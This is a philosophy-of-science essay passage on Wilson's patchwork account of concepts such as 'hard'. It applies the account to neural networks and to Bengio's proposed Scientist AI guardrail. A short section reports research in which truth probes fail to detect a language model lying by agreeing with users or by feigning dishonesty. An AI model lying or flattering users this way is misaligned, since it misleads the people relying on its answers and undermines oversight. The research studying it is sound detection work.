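Brandom instead questions Wilson's description of each patch as a compromise between the objective world and our own instruments and interests. If all our predicates behave as Wilson says, we have no others with which to describe the objective world, and Brandom asks what we then mean when we talk about properties. He also doubts that quantum mechanics will give Wilson the secure foundation he expects, since the successive descriptions of colliding billiard balls only led back to where they started.

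Brandom's doubt counts more against a single final vocabulary than against realism. We can use one patch to correct another without having a final vocabulary. John Frederic Daniell needed no complete theory of heat to show that Josiah Wedgwood's kiln temperatures were far too high. The equations for frictionless flow predicted that a moving boat meets no drag, which was false whatever vocabulary people used. The realism that survives is modest. It implies that we can discover that our descriptions are wrong about the world, but not that any one description is how the world really is.

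### Engineers' words or everyone's

Brandom's most serious question about method is how far Wilson's conclusions extend. On the narrowest of his three readings, which he treats as the null hypothesis, they apply only to words as engineers use them, perhaps because engineers use smooth functions and differential equations to describe a world that is quantum-mechanical underneath. Milkov thinks the project would be more appealing if Wilson confined it to engineering and applied mathematics.

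On the widest reading, every empirical word already has this structure of local uses, and we notice it in technical words because people have studied those closely. For example, there are long books on how to measure hardness but none on how to measure untidiness. On the middle reading, a word develops the structure when people use it in demanding enough ways, for instance by requiring exact numbers or building machines to measure what it describes.

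Wilson leans towards the widest reading. He told Marshall that colour words depend on supporting arrangements as complicated as any in science, and that he concentrates on science because applied mathematicians have already worked out how some of its arrangements function. He also thinks similar complications can arise in law and everyday moral judgement, although he has deliberately avoided moral examples.

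Patchworks don't seem to be confined to engineering terms. "Red" and "ice" are counterexamples, and De Benedetto and La Rosa list "species", "gold", "homology" and "attention" among the words that researchers have found to be patchworks. Since most of these examples come from science, Brandom suggests looking at law, where generations of judges have publicly extended words like "contract" and "property" and explained their reasons. He hasn't studied this himself, but he thinks Wilson's ideas would very likely apply.

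The word "mother" is an example in his favour, which Shapiro and Roberts take from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. Before egg donation and surrogacy, the woman who supplied the egg was also the woman who gave birth. Once these could be different women, legal systems extended the word in different ways. In the United Kingdom, the woman who carries a child is its legal mother at birth, whoever supplied the egg. In a 1993 case where one woman had supplied the egg and another had given birth, the Supreme Court of California held that both had a claim under the statute. It chose the woman who had intended to raise the child, who was also the genetic mother.

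This split involved no equation or measuring instrument, which counts against the narrowest reading. The split fits the middle reading best, because the word caused no such trouble until a new technology pushed it beyond its ordinary use. The widest reading is hard to test, because studying a word closely enough to find hidden structure also pushes it beyond its ordinary use.

Even the middle reading may claim too much by saying that *any* descriptive word will split. "Carbon", in the sense of an element with six protons in each nucleus, applies equally well in a pencil lead, a diamond under enormous pressure and the inside of a star. At around two trillion degrees, protons themselves break up, but the word then stops applying because no carbon is left, not because its use has split.

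### Other descriptions of the same facts

Perhaps older ideas such as ambiguity, vagueness and context-dependence can account for these facts without patches or façades, though Brandom considers them "hopelessly crude" for the purpose. Two sentences help to test these three ideas and three other descriptions. "Lead is harder than nylon" is true if hardness means stiffness but false if it means yield stress. The reverse holds for "Quenching hardens steel".

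| Description of "hard" | "Lead is harder than nylon" | "Quenching hardens steel" |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, or has related senses | True in one sense, false in another | True in one sense, false in another |
| Vague | Borderline | True |
| Context-dependent | Varies with the setting | True in a steelworks |
| Open-textured | Not yet decided | True |
| Partially denotes two properties | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |

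The ambiguity account works best for "weight", which a physicist can replace with three other words. Its answer about lead and nylon is also sensible. But speakers don't treat "hard" as they treat "bank". "She left her savings and her canoe at the bank" sounds like a joke because it uses two meanings of "bank" at once. "The tyre and the blade are both too hard" doesn't sound like a joke, even though the tyre is too stiff and the blade's yield stress is too high.

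De Benedetto and La Rosa show formally that treating patches as unrelated loses the links between them. They start from a method of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, on which a theoretical word refers to something that makes the theory's laws true. The method works for each patch on its own, but applying it that way doesn't record, for example, that "weight" keeps its reference between Newtonian mechanics and the mechanics of viscous fluids while "force" (on Wilson's view) does not.

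Joining all the patches' laws with "and" can produce a contradiction. If one patch's law is that hardness is stiffness and another's is that quenching steel greatly increases hardness, no property satisfies both, and on Carnap's method the word then refers to an arbitrary thing. Joining the laws with "or" avoids the contradiction, but the resulting claim is so weak that it implies only what follows from each patch's laws separately.

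Their own solution treats the word as ambiguous, with a separate definition in each patch, but adds explicit conditions on which words must keep their reference between which patches. They argue that this also preserves Carnap's division between what is true by definition and what is true as a matter of fact, which Wilson had said patchworks rule out.

Vagueness explains why there is no sharp line between hard and soft cheese. People can remove much of it by stipulation, as when Shapiro and Roberts suggest calling a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres in height. But no cut-off for "hard" would rank lead and nylon, because lead is much stiffer but yields at a much lower stress. A bigger difference makes the answer clearer in an ordinary borderline case, but it would be no clearer which of these two is harder if lead were even stiffer and yielded even sooner.

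"Clever" may be a better model for "hard" than "tall" is, because it is vague how much skill with numbers should count relative to skill with people. If "hard" is vague in the same way, that would explain why lead and nylon have no clear ranking. However, this account suggests that we lack an agreed weighting of stiffness against yield stress, and neither the rubber industry nor the steel industry has any use for one.

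Context-dependence is the rival account hardest to distinguish from Wilson's. Just as someone can be tall for a jockey, a material can be hard by a steelmaker's standards. This account gives the right results for both test sentences, and for the watermelon that is red to a greengrocer and green to a painter. But people who use a word like "here" know that its reference shifts, whereas engineers didn't know that the reference of "surface speed" had shifted. Context also doesn't always supply an answer, as with the explorers on the cold world.

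The extra arcs of a rainbow are a problem for accounts that appeal to ambiguity or context-dependence, because "brightness" names the same property on both sides of the bow and only the inferences we can safely draw from it differ. Wilson's account covers this case because a word can name the same property in two of his patches and still permit different inferences in each.

Linguists call a word *polysemous* if it has several related senses, as "mouth" does when applied to rivers and people. Novick and Haueis say that patchworks inherently involve "structured polysemy", so calling a word polysemous is compatible with Wilson's account and usually leads to the same verdicts. But it leaves out the structure, such as where one sense stops being reliable and what we can safely carry over to the next.

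Milkov thinks linguists have already dealt with words that only seem to name one property, by studying which words occur together. In his example, decayed fish is "putrid", decayed butter is "rancid" and decayed eggs are "addled". But here English has three words, and speakers know which food each goes with. The single word "hard" is used for both rubber and steel, and a list of the nouns it accompanies would not show that hardness tests for the two materials respond to different properties.

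Friedrich Waismann's *open texture* is closer to Wilson's view. A word has open texture if there could be a thing for which neither the word's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size, or that could be revived from death, and asked whether it would be a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. Tightening the definition of "cat" can't rule out every such case, because nobody can foresee them all. Shapiro and Roberts explain that when one occurs, speakers can decide whether the word applies, let it take on several related meanings, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother".

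Open texture fits the green rubies and the glassy water, and leads to the same conclusion about them as Wilson's account. It fits lead and nylon less well. Both materials are familiar, and established use provides two ways to rank them, whereas Waismann's definition would lead us to expect none. The wing is a third kind of case, because engineers had no doubt about how to extend "surface speed".

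In a later series of papers, Waismann used an example closer to the case of hardness, a world in which the number of hourglasses that run out in a day keeps changing and no two ways of measuring time stay in a constant ratio. He asked whether time would still be what it is now, and found no sharp line between the uses of "time" that define the concept and those that don't. People in that world would have too many measures of time, much as engineers have too many measures of hardness.

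*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. Whiting's first complaint about Wilson is much the same. Waismann's cat example invites the objection, because he introduces the animal by asking whether he can be absolutely certain that there is a cat next door. Shapiro and Roberts reply that Waismann's point doesn't depend on certainty. We could know everything about the gigantic animal and still have to decide what to call it.

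Hartry Field introduced *partial denotation*, which Wilson adopted in 1982 for words like "ave", in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). His main example is Isaac Newton's word "mass". Einstein's theory replaces Newton's single quantity with two. A body's rest mass is the same for every observer, while its relativistic mass grows with its speed and is 25 percent greater than its rest mass at 60 percent of the speed of light. Newtonians held both that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass, and that a body's mass doesn't depend on who measures it, which is true only of rest mass.

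Field proposed that Newton's word partially denoted both quantities. Neither of the two claims then has a truth value, but their conjunction is false because it is false on both readings. Although this sounds odd, it matches what we want to say about Newton, that he was not clearly wrong on either point but can't have been right on both.

Partial denotation also gives a reasonable result for lead and nylon, but it goes wrong with steel. If "hard" partially denotes stiffness and yield stress everywhere, then "Quenching hardens steel", which blacksmiths have said for centuries, is neither true nor false. The obvious repair is to say that "hard" denotes only one of the two properties in a steelworks, and partially denotes both only where no local practice has settled which one is meant. Field's idea then becomes part of Wilson's account rather than a rival to it.

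### Fixed but unknown, or unsettled

Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, suggests that we can tell whether a word's reference is likely to be stable by looking at how close together its possible referents are.

A word can keep its reference even when people's beliefs about the referent are badly wrong, provided the things it could refer to are very different from one another. In one of Norton's examples, Jews, Christians and Muslims describe Jerusalem in contradictory ways, but they are all talking about the same city because no other city nearby fits their descriptions better. In another, a bag of coins that weigh about 5 grams each weighs 51 grams, and we conclude that it contains 10 coins because 10 is the whole number closest to 10.2.

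If the candidates are close together, a small change in the description picks out a different one. The functions *y* = *x* and *y* = sin *x* differ by less than 0.0002 at *x* = 0.1, but at *x* = 3 the first is 3 and the second is 0.14. Someone with only rough measurements near zero couldn't tell which function they came from.

Norton uses this to reply to the historian Thomas Kuhn, who argued that "mass" refers to different things in Newton's theory and Einstein's. Norton argues that if the candidates are sparse, the word can keep its reference when the theory changes. But sparseness doesn't guarantee a single best candidate. A 52.5-gram bag is as close to 10 coins as to 11. Field's two kinds of mass seem to fit equally well in the same way, as do *bird* and *flying thing* for Edwin's "ave". "Temperature" in Wedgwood's kilns is more like the 51-gram bag, because one quantity fits what people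 already knew about heat far better than any rival.

Counting the good candidates for a word's meaning probably gives the best evidence available, because physicists can often do it before anyone has decided how to extend the word. A defender of fixed meaning might add a candidate by saying that "hard" could name a single odd property, which is stiffness in rubber and resistance to permanent deformation in metal. This property exactly fits how both industries use the word. But so do countless other odd properties, which differ only in how they apply to plastics or to materials nobody has made yet. If they all count as candidates, it is harder to believe that past use had picked out one.

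Another kind of evidence is whether disagreement shrinks as people learn more, as it should if it comes from ignorance. Chemists who disagreed about whether a sample was gold could settle this by testing it. But microscopists and embryologists know the same facts about glassy water, and still only the microscopists call it ice.

Psychologists could test this by turning the island story into an experiment. They would teach two groups an invented word from the same samples, show them the same new objects in different orders, and then tell both groups everything about all the objects. If the groups still disagreed, their training had probably not settled how to apply the word. Agreement would be weaker evidence of a fixed meaning, because people can also agree on a convention, as physicists did when they reserved "velocity" for the speed measured from the roadside.

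There is little reason to believe in a fixed meaning that leaves no trace in use, in nature or in anything people will later say, because such a meaning wouldn't explain anything speakers do. However, none of the above could refute someone who believes in it.

The difference between the two views often matters less in practice than in theory. Suppose two of the explorers bet on whether the stones are red. One of them has won if the word has a fixed but unknown meaning, and neither has if its meaning is unsettled. Since no measurement could show who had won, whoever holds the stakes should return them either way. A jeweller who wants to buy the stones can just ask what colour they will be in her shop.

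The difference between not knowing a fact and not having settled how to use a word matters to someone deciding whether to keep investigating, and it affects how to interpret a probability for "These stones are red". In the 1780s nobody could reliably measure the temperature at which cast iron melts, but concluding that "temperature" had no settled meaning in a furnace would have been a mistake, because better instruments later found the answer. The explorers' question about what to call the stones is different because better instruments would not answer it.

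## Whether trained networks learn one concept or many local ones

When researchers test a neural network, they often find that it seems to apply a concept differently in different contexts. It may handle "force" or "true" well in familiar cases and badly in others. This looks like Wilson's patches, but it can have three different causes.

- *Fragmented learning*: the world has one law, and the network learns pieces of it. Gravity works the same way in every solar system, so a network that needs a separate rule for each one has failed to learn gravity.
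- *Inherited splitting*: people already use a word in several local ways, and the network reproduces them. A network that links "hard" to stiffness in texts about rubber and to yield stress in texts about steel has learned English correctly.
- *Merging*: the network treats as one thing what experts keep apart, such as mass and weight.

A network may split a concept because the split is already in its data, or because it has learned a single concept in fragments. Only the first, inherited kind is the phenomenon Wilson describes. More and better data should fix fragmented learning, but it shouldn't remove an inherited split.

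### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, only to predict where planets would be next, using ten million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. On solar systems that were not in its training data, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays put. A hundred steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

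Johannes Kepler also predicted orbits well, by fitting ellipses and without a theory of force. To find out whether the network had learned more than how to predict orbits, the researchers tested its *inductive bias*, the way it tends to generalize from a few examples. In Newton's mechanics, everything about an orbit follows from its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. So they made 100 small datasets in which the answer was always a simple function of the state, and fine-tuned (briefly retrained) a separate copy of the network on each. If the network sorts orbits by their state, the copies should give similar answers when the states are similar and different answers when they differ. The transformer did far worse on this test than an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state directly. Its copies often gave similar answers for very different states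 and different answers for nearly identical ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output the gravitational force on a planet. They looked for the law behind its outputs using symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies. In the formulas, *r* is the distance and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses.

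| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^(*m*₂))) |

The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's forces in all five samples. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

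The network in that result failed to learn the one law, which is fragmented learning, but it didn't learn five local laws either. A local law needs a domain in which it works, and the five "galaxies" aren't separate domains. According to the paper's appendix, each is a random draw of 1,000 points from one test set, so the samples don't differ in their kind of star or size of orbit. A network with five local laws would have shown the same mixture of them in every sample. The formulas are also the kind a search returns when nothing simple fits. Three of them don't contain the distance, and since no simulated planet has more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass, the formula for either galaxy 2 or galaxy 5 is practically a constant, depending on which mass is the planet's.

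Simpler training data didn't help much. With only two bodies of similar mass, the search returned *m*₁/e^*r*. This formula is still wrong, although the force correctly grows with one of the masses and shrinks with distance.

The researchers also compared five types of network on two simpler worlds, a marker moving along a short line and the board game Othello. They scored each network on how consistently it gave the same answer for the same state and on how well it told different states apart. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. On a line with five positions, an LSTM (an older design that reads its input step by step) scored 0.78 for consistency and 0.92 for telling states apart, and the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. In Othello the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, although its top choice of next move was legal 99.9 percent of the time.

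The Othello networks tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. This is a mild case of merging, since players distinguish such boards but predicting a legal move doesn't require it. The transformer had still learned much about the board. After further training to judge which colour had more tiles, it was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for a transformer that had never trained on the game.

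### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of the failure to how the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random code, so the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, a simple linear readout of the codes recovered the true coordinates only roughly (R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect), and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate distances between points, the network could hardly learn a law that depends on distance.

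They made three changes in a simplified version of the problem.

1. They gave the network the coordinates as plain numbers, so that nearby positions looked similar from the start.
2. They added random noise to the past positions during training. Without it, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity.
3. They let the network see only the last two positions instead of a long history.

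The third change produced the forces, and Newton's law explains why. For a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*².

A network with two positions can calculate everything here except the acceleration, so that is what it has to learn. With a hundred positions it can fit an ellipse instead. Liu and colleagues checked which quantities a linear readout could recover from each network:

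| Positions the network sees | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Fragmentation is therefore not inevitable, at least in this small world. The network with the long history also learns one coherent description, Kepler's, and it predicts better over long stretches because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Which description a network learns depends partly on what is easiest to calculate from its inputs, much as engineers choose variables to suit the problem.

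The result is narrower than the contrast with Vafa and colleagues suggests. All the simulated planets orbit a star of the same mass, so the force depends only on position, and the experiment doesn't test whether the network would apply the same law around a heavier star. Also, even when researchers can read a quantity out of a network, the network may not use it to make predictions. A fairer comparison would fine-tune the new network to output forces and run the same formula search on them.

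The researchers also knew the law they were looking for. Two positions are enough to predict a planet's motion, but not how well a piece of copper resists denting, which depends on how much it has already been hammered. A restriction that helps a network learn a single law in one domain can therefore make another domain impossible to learn.

### Laws of invented worlds

Vafa and colleagues also gave orbits to three leading language models of 2025, along with a few force values that weren't labelled as forces. The models mostly did poorly at predicting the remaining values. Newer models do much better at finding unfamiliar laws. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *UNSATZ*, tested nine of them on 80 simulated systems with newly generated equations, from chemical reactions to competing populations. An agent runs experiments up to a set limit and writes a program that describes the system, and standard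 software fits the program's parameters. The benchmark then tests the program under conditions outside the ordinary range, under interventions, and over much longer runs. In most systems, the agent passes if the program's error stays below a tenth of the system's variation on every group of tests.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 worlds and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven models solved between 17 and 24. In 55 percent of the failures, the agent's experiments had provided enough data, because the true equations passed the tests once their unknown coefficients were fitted to that data.

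One failure shows how a good local fit can go wrong in a new regime. An agent using DeepSeek v4.1 Flash revised its model of two competing populations and cut its error on the purchased data by 76 percent. Its error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. At the lowest feed rate, the revised equation for a population *b* was

d*b*/d*t* = −0.427*b* + 0.441*b*².

The population shrinks below 0.97 and grows without limit above it. The agent's experiments at that feed rate never went above 0.97, so its data contained no sign of this growth. This is fragmented learning, because the same equations govern the population on both sides of that threshold.

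Ji and colleagues tested transfer by building the same mechanism into two related worlds. In the second, it acted on different variables within different equations. A control world was identical to the second except that it lacked the mechanism. Some agents started with a correct program for the first world, which they had either discovered or been given. The others started with an incorrect program or none.

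| Starting point | Related world solved | Control world solved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program for the first world | 15 of 42 | 2 of 42 |
| No correct program | 5 of 64 | 1 of 64 |

A correct law thus helped mainly where it applied. But 27 of the 42 attempts with a correct program still failed, so agents can't yet reliably apply a mechanism in new surroundings. Evidence that agents benefit from their own discoveries is also limited, because only six of these studies began with an agent solving the first world. In five of those six, an agent then solved the related world, compared with two when a fresh agent started without a program.

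They also found that, of the 230 programs that passed the tests, 224 contained different terms from the true program and 25 had a different number of hidden variables. This is a reason not to judge a network by whether its internal description looks familiar.

### Atoms under pressure

Materials scientists use networks called *interatomic potentials* to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and from it the forces, far faster than a quantum-mechanical calculation can. Most of the training data describes materials near ordinary pressure. Loew, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Machine Learning Potentials under Pressure*, tested eight published potentials at up to 150 GPa, a little more than the pressure at the boundary between the Earth's mantle and core. The error in energy grew for all of them. For the most accurate it rose from 4 to 42 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom,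 and for the oldest from 34 to 347. (Thermal energy at room temperature is about 25 meV.)

Potentials with similar errors in a familiar regime can also have very different errors outside it. *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (De Breuck, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared five potentials whose errors at 25 GPa were between 56 and 68 meV per atom. At 150 GPa their errors ranged from 381 to 4,976 meV per atom. Of the four trained on the same data, TensorNet was the most accurate at ordinary pressure, but at 150 GPa it was the worst of all five. M3GNet moved from second-worst to best.

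The potentials also failed in different ways. With TensorNet, simulated crystals collapsed under the load, and their volumes were wrong by 31 percent on average. MACE usually gave nearly the right volume, but its average energy error was large, mainly because the calculation broke down on a few structures.

These networks resemble the islanders who extend "ave" in different ways after the same training, but here there is a right answer, which researchers can calculate at any pressure with the same quantum-mechanical method. This is fragmented learning, and training on high-pressure data largely corrected it. De Breuck and colleagues trained two versions of a new potential, one of them also on data from compressed crystals. The two were equally accurate at ordinary pressure, but at 150 GPa the error was 21 meV per atom with the extra data and 69 without it. How researchers add the data also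 matters. When Loew and colleagues retrained the best of their eight potentials on high-pressure data, its error at 150 GPa fell from 42 to 32 meV per atom, but its error at zero pressure rose from 4 to 25.

A network can also get one quantity right and a closely related one wrong. *Melt-Quench Failures and Practical Solutions for Universal Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) covers disordered solids made by melting a material and cooling it quickly in simulation. One potential, UPET, reproduced the forces almost perfectly and the energies to within 45 meV per atom, but its pressures were wrong by 7.9 GPa on average. Pressure depends on how steeply energy changes with volume. If each atom takes up 15 cubic ångströms, an energy error that changes by 7 meV per atom as the material expands by 1 percent would produce a pressure error of about that size. Checking the energies therefore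 doesn't show that the pressures are right.

De Breuck and colleagues also describe what looks more like a split inherited from the training data. Much of the field's data follows the conventions of the Materials Project, a large public database. Its calculations include an extra term for certain oxides and fluorides but not for other compounds, so "energy" in the database refers to slightly different quantities depending on what a material contains. A network that reproduces the jump between these quantities has correctly learned how the database uses the word.

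The researchers say that such jumps are hard for a smooth network to fit and keep its error from falling below a certain level. Their own design had an error of 20 meV per atom with the older conventions and 13.6 meV per atom with consistent ones. Still, this is a weak example of Wilson's phenomenon, because the database's designers chose the split deliberately and both calculations are meant to approximate the same physical quantity.

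### One direction or several

Other researchers look for concepts inside a network. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If inputs with some feature lie consistently to one side of inputs without it, the line from one group to the other gives a *direction* for the concept. Two directions have a cosine similarity of 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

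Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested whether 46 vision networks use the same direction for a concept in very different kinds of image. For the change from two to three, they used handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. Within one kind of image, they found a consistent direction in 99.1 percent of tests across ten concepts, but between kinds they found a shared direction in only 52.2 percent. The shared-direction figure was 99.3 percent for the change from dog to horse and 18.3 percent for the change from dry to wet.

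Dots and spheres make the clearest comparison, since three dots and three spheres have the same number. In a network trained to label images, the directions for these had a cosine similarity of about 0.05, so its learning was fragmented. The digit 3 is a sign for three rather than three of anything, so a separate direction for it may be correct. "Clean" is harder to classify. A clean pool has clear water and a clean room has things put away, so separate directions could reflect a split in how people use the word.

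Networks whose directions were more consistent within each kind of image also tended to share them more between kinds. In CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, all four kinds of image shared a direction for two to three. But "shared" here only means more similar than expected by chance, and some of these similarities were below 0.2.

Language models show a similar pattern. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) compared the directions that most strongly promote a concept in different contexts. For most of the models, the cosine similarity stayed below 0.2, and a direction kept only 10 to 40 percent of its alignment when moved to another context. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) adds that the relations among a concept's local versions stay consistent. If so, the versions are more like the sheets of Wilson's atlas, with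 rules for getting from one to another, than like unrelated fragments. Neither result shows what causes the variation, since a network could represent a word differently across contexts even if the word always names the same property.

### Directions for truth

A direction for truth would be especially useful, for instance for detecting a model's false answers. It would also be relevant to the Scientist AI, a system proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to estimate whether statements are true. Researchers look for such a direction by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal numbers as input. They usually score the probe by how often it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means every pair is ranked backwards.

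*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative facts and tested them on the negated versions. In early layers, probes that were nearly perfect on the affirmative sentences scored about 0 on the negated ones, reversing true and false. In the middle layers, probes worked on both. The early probes may have detected whether the words belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do in both the true sentence "Paris is in France" and the false sentence "Paris is not in France". The training sentences didn't separate this property from truth, just as the Druids' island didn't separate birds from flying things.

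*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that probes steadily lose accuracy as the wording of a statement moves away from the model's training data. This is the clearest case of a model learning many local concepts of truth instead of one, because rewording a statement without changing its meaning can't change whether it is true. But *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple facts did better on exam questions than probes trained on the exam questions themselves, so some of what they detect carries over from one kind of statement to another.

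Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and local directions coexist. In the language model Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the others. The probes almost entirely failed on two kinds of lying, with scores of about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the researchers told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and counted its true statements as lies because they went against what the user expected.

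These two failures are weak evidence that the model has several local concepts of truth instead of one. The labels for lying record whether the model was honest or did what the user expected, and a dishonest answer can still be correct. The researchers use "truthfulness" for different properties, so a probe for the truth of statements should fail on some of these labels. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, and conclude that a general truth direction exists. But this direction groups true statements with the lies in one dataset and with the honest answers in another, so it can't simply represent whether a statement is true.

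The general directions may also contribute little to the model's answers. When the researchers pushed the model's internal state along a direction specific to one domain, its confidence in correct answers rose, but pushing it along the general direction made its answers slightly worse.

### Treating different things as one

Merging is easiest to see in logic, where experts distinguish a valid argument from a plausible conclusion. "All birds can swim; sparrows are birds; so sparrows can swim" is valid, but its conclusion is false. To study how language models confuse the two, *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found one direction for arguments the model labels valid and another for statements it labels plausible. People make the same mistake, so a model could have learned it from their writing. But both properties are well defined, so the confusion is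 an error rather than a case of unsettled usage.

A physics network called Walrus may also merge different phenomena. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) subtracted its average internal state for smooth flows from its average state for flows with vortices. Adding this difference to the network's state for a smooth flow made vortices appear. Adding the same difference increased convection in a heated fluid and swirling in a compressible gas, which is good evidence against the idea that networks must learn each domain separately. The difference also turned moving spots into spirals in a simulated chemical reaction, where nothing flows and fluid vortices don't exist.

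Fear and colleagues call this a direction for vorticity, but vorticity is the local rotation of a fluid, and a smooth flow whose layers move at different speeds has it without any swirls. The direction more likely represents swirling shapes. If so, Walrus has one concept that fits both the fluids and the chemicals, and it was the researchers who merged swirling shapes with rotation when they named it. The network would be making a mistake only if it predicted that the chemical spirals would behave like rotating fluid.

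### Testing for an inherited split

None of these experiments used a descriptive word like "hard", which people are known to apply to different properties in different materials. Researchers could find a language model's direction for "harder" in texts about rubber and again in texts about steel. They could then compare the two directions with the method in *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), which splits a concept's direction in each setting into a part common to all settings and a remainder specific to that one.

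The directions would have to follow the right properties as well as differ, since context changes a model's directions anyway. If the model inherited the split from the way people use the word, the rubber direction should rank lead above nylon, because lead is stiffer, and the steel direction should rank nylon above lead, because nylon has the higher yield stress. Researchers could then repeat the test on models trained on more text. If the gap between the two directions comes from fragmented learning, it should shrink, as the potentials' errors did after training on compressed crystals. If it comes from the way people use the word, it should persist.

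## How a world model should answer when a word's use is unsettled

A language model could learn exactly how rubber makers and steelmakers use "hard" and still have no good reply to someone who simply asks whether lead is harder than nylon. The difficulty is greatest for a system like Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, which would have to give each statement a probability of being true, because a single number can't express "it depends what you mean".

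### Assertions and truth variables

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Scientist AI as a safer alternative to AI agents, which plan and act to achieve goals. The Scientist AI would explain and predict the world without acting in it. Its world model would generate theories to explain the data, and its inference machine would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use the system for research, and developers could use it as a *guardrail* that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

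A system that learns from human writing may learn what people say instead of what is true. To prevent this, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, divide the training data into two kinds of record. Measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a *communication act*, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. One example is the record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. This record is true if the Society made that statement, whether or not the statement itself is true.

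Whenever a communication act asserts a claim *x*, the system must also consider a *truth variable*, "*x* is true". This variable has two possible values, and because nobody observes it directly, the system estimates its probability from all the other evidence. Truth variables are useful because one fact can explain many assertions. For instance, if a compound has some property, that explains why chemists in different countries report it.

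The Predictor, the trained part of the system, takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns a number between 0 and 1. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a broad set of starting assumptions and a fixed body of data. The developers never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest in this sense, though it can still be mistaken.

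### Statements without a definite truth value

In this scheme, a statement gets a variable only if it describes "a determinate property of the world". "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" qualifies, although nobody knows yet whether it is true. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" don't qualify, but someone can rewrite them as statements that do, such as "Yoshua prefers the color red over others". Bengio and colleagues treat contested moral claims similarly. People who disagree about whether moral claims can be true still agree that it is true or false that a certain person said "torture is wrong". The argument for the system's accuracy covers only claims that have determinate truth values.

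They also allow for ambiguity. The Predictor should not confidently rule out the meaning the asker intended, so its probability should reflect any remaining doubt about the meaning.

Bengio and colleagues don't cite Wilson, and his argument concerns human speakers, so applying it to their system extends both. The extension seems natural, though, because a patchwork word can get past all these provisions. "Red is the best color" is recognizably a matter of taste, but "Lead is harder than nylon" looks like an ordinary physical claim. It has the same form as "Steel is harder than butter", which is true. To find the problem, a program that sorts statements would need information that tests of hardness disagree about this particular pair, which neither the grammar nor a list of suspect words provides. Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for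 it.

Even the Flat Earth Society's sentence is about acceleration, a word with more than one use. The Society means that a flat Earth is speeding up through space, and Bengio and colleagues rightly expect the system to give that a negligible probability. But an accelerometer lying on a table registers an upward acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared, which in general relativity is the table's acceleration relative to free fall. In this sense, a physicist could truthfully say, in nearly the same words as the Society, that the ground under your feet is accelerating upward.

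Giving such a claim a single truth variable could also make the system far too confident. Suppose seven handbooks for seal makers say that lead is harder than nylon, and three for bearing makers say the opposite. If the system treats the ten as independent reports of one fact, each 90% likely to be right, the odds that lead is harder come to 9⁷/9³, or 6,561 to 1. The system would be almost certain that lead is harder just because there were more handbooks for seal makers.

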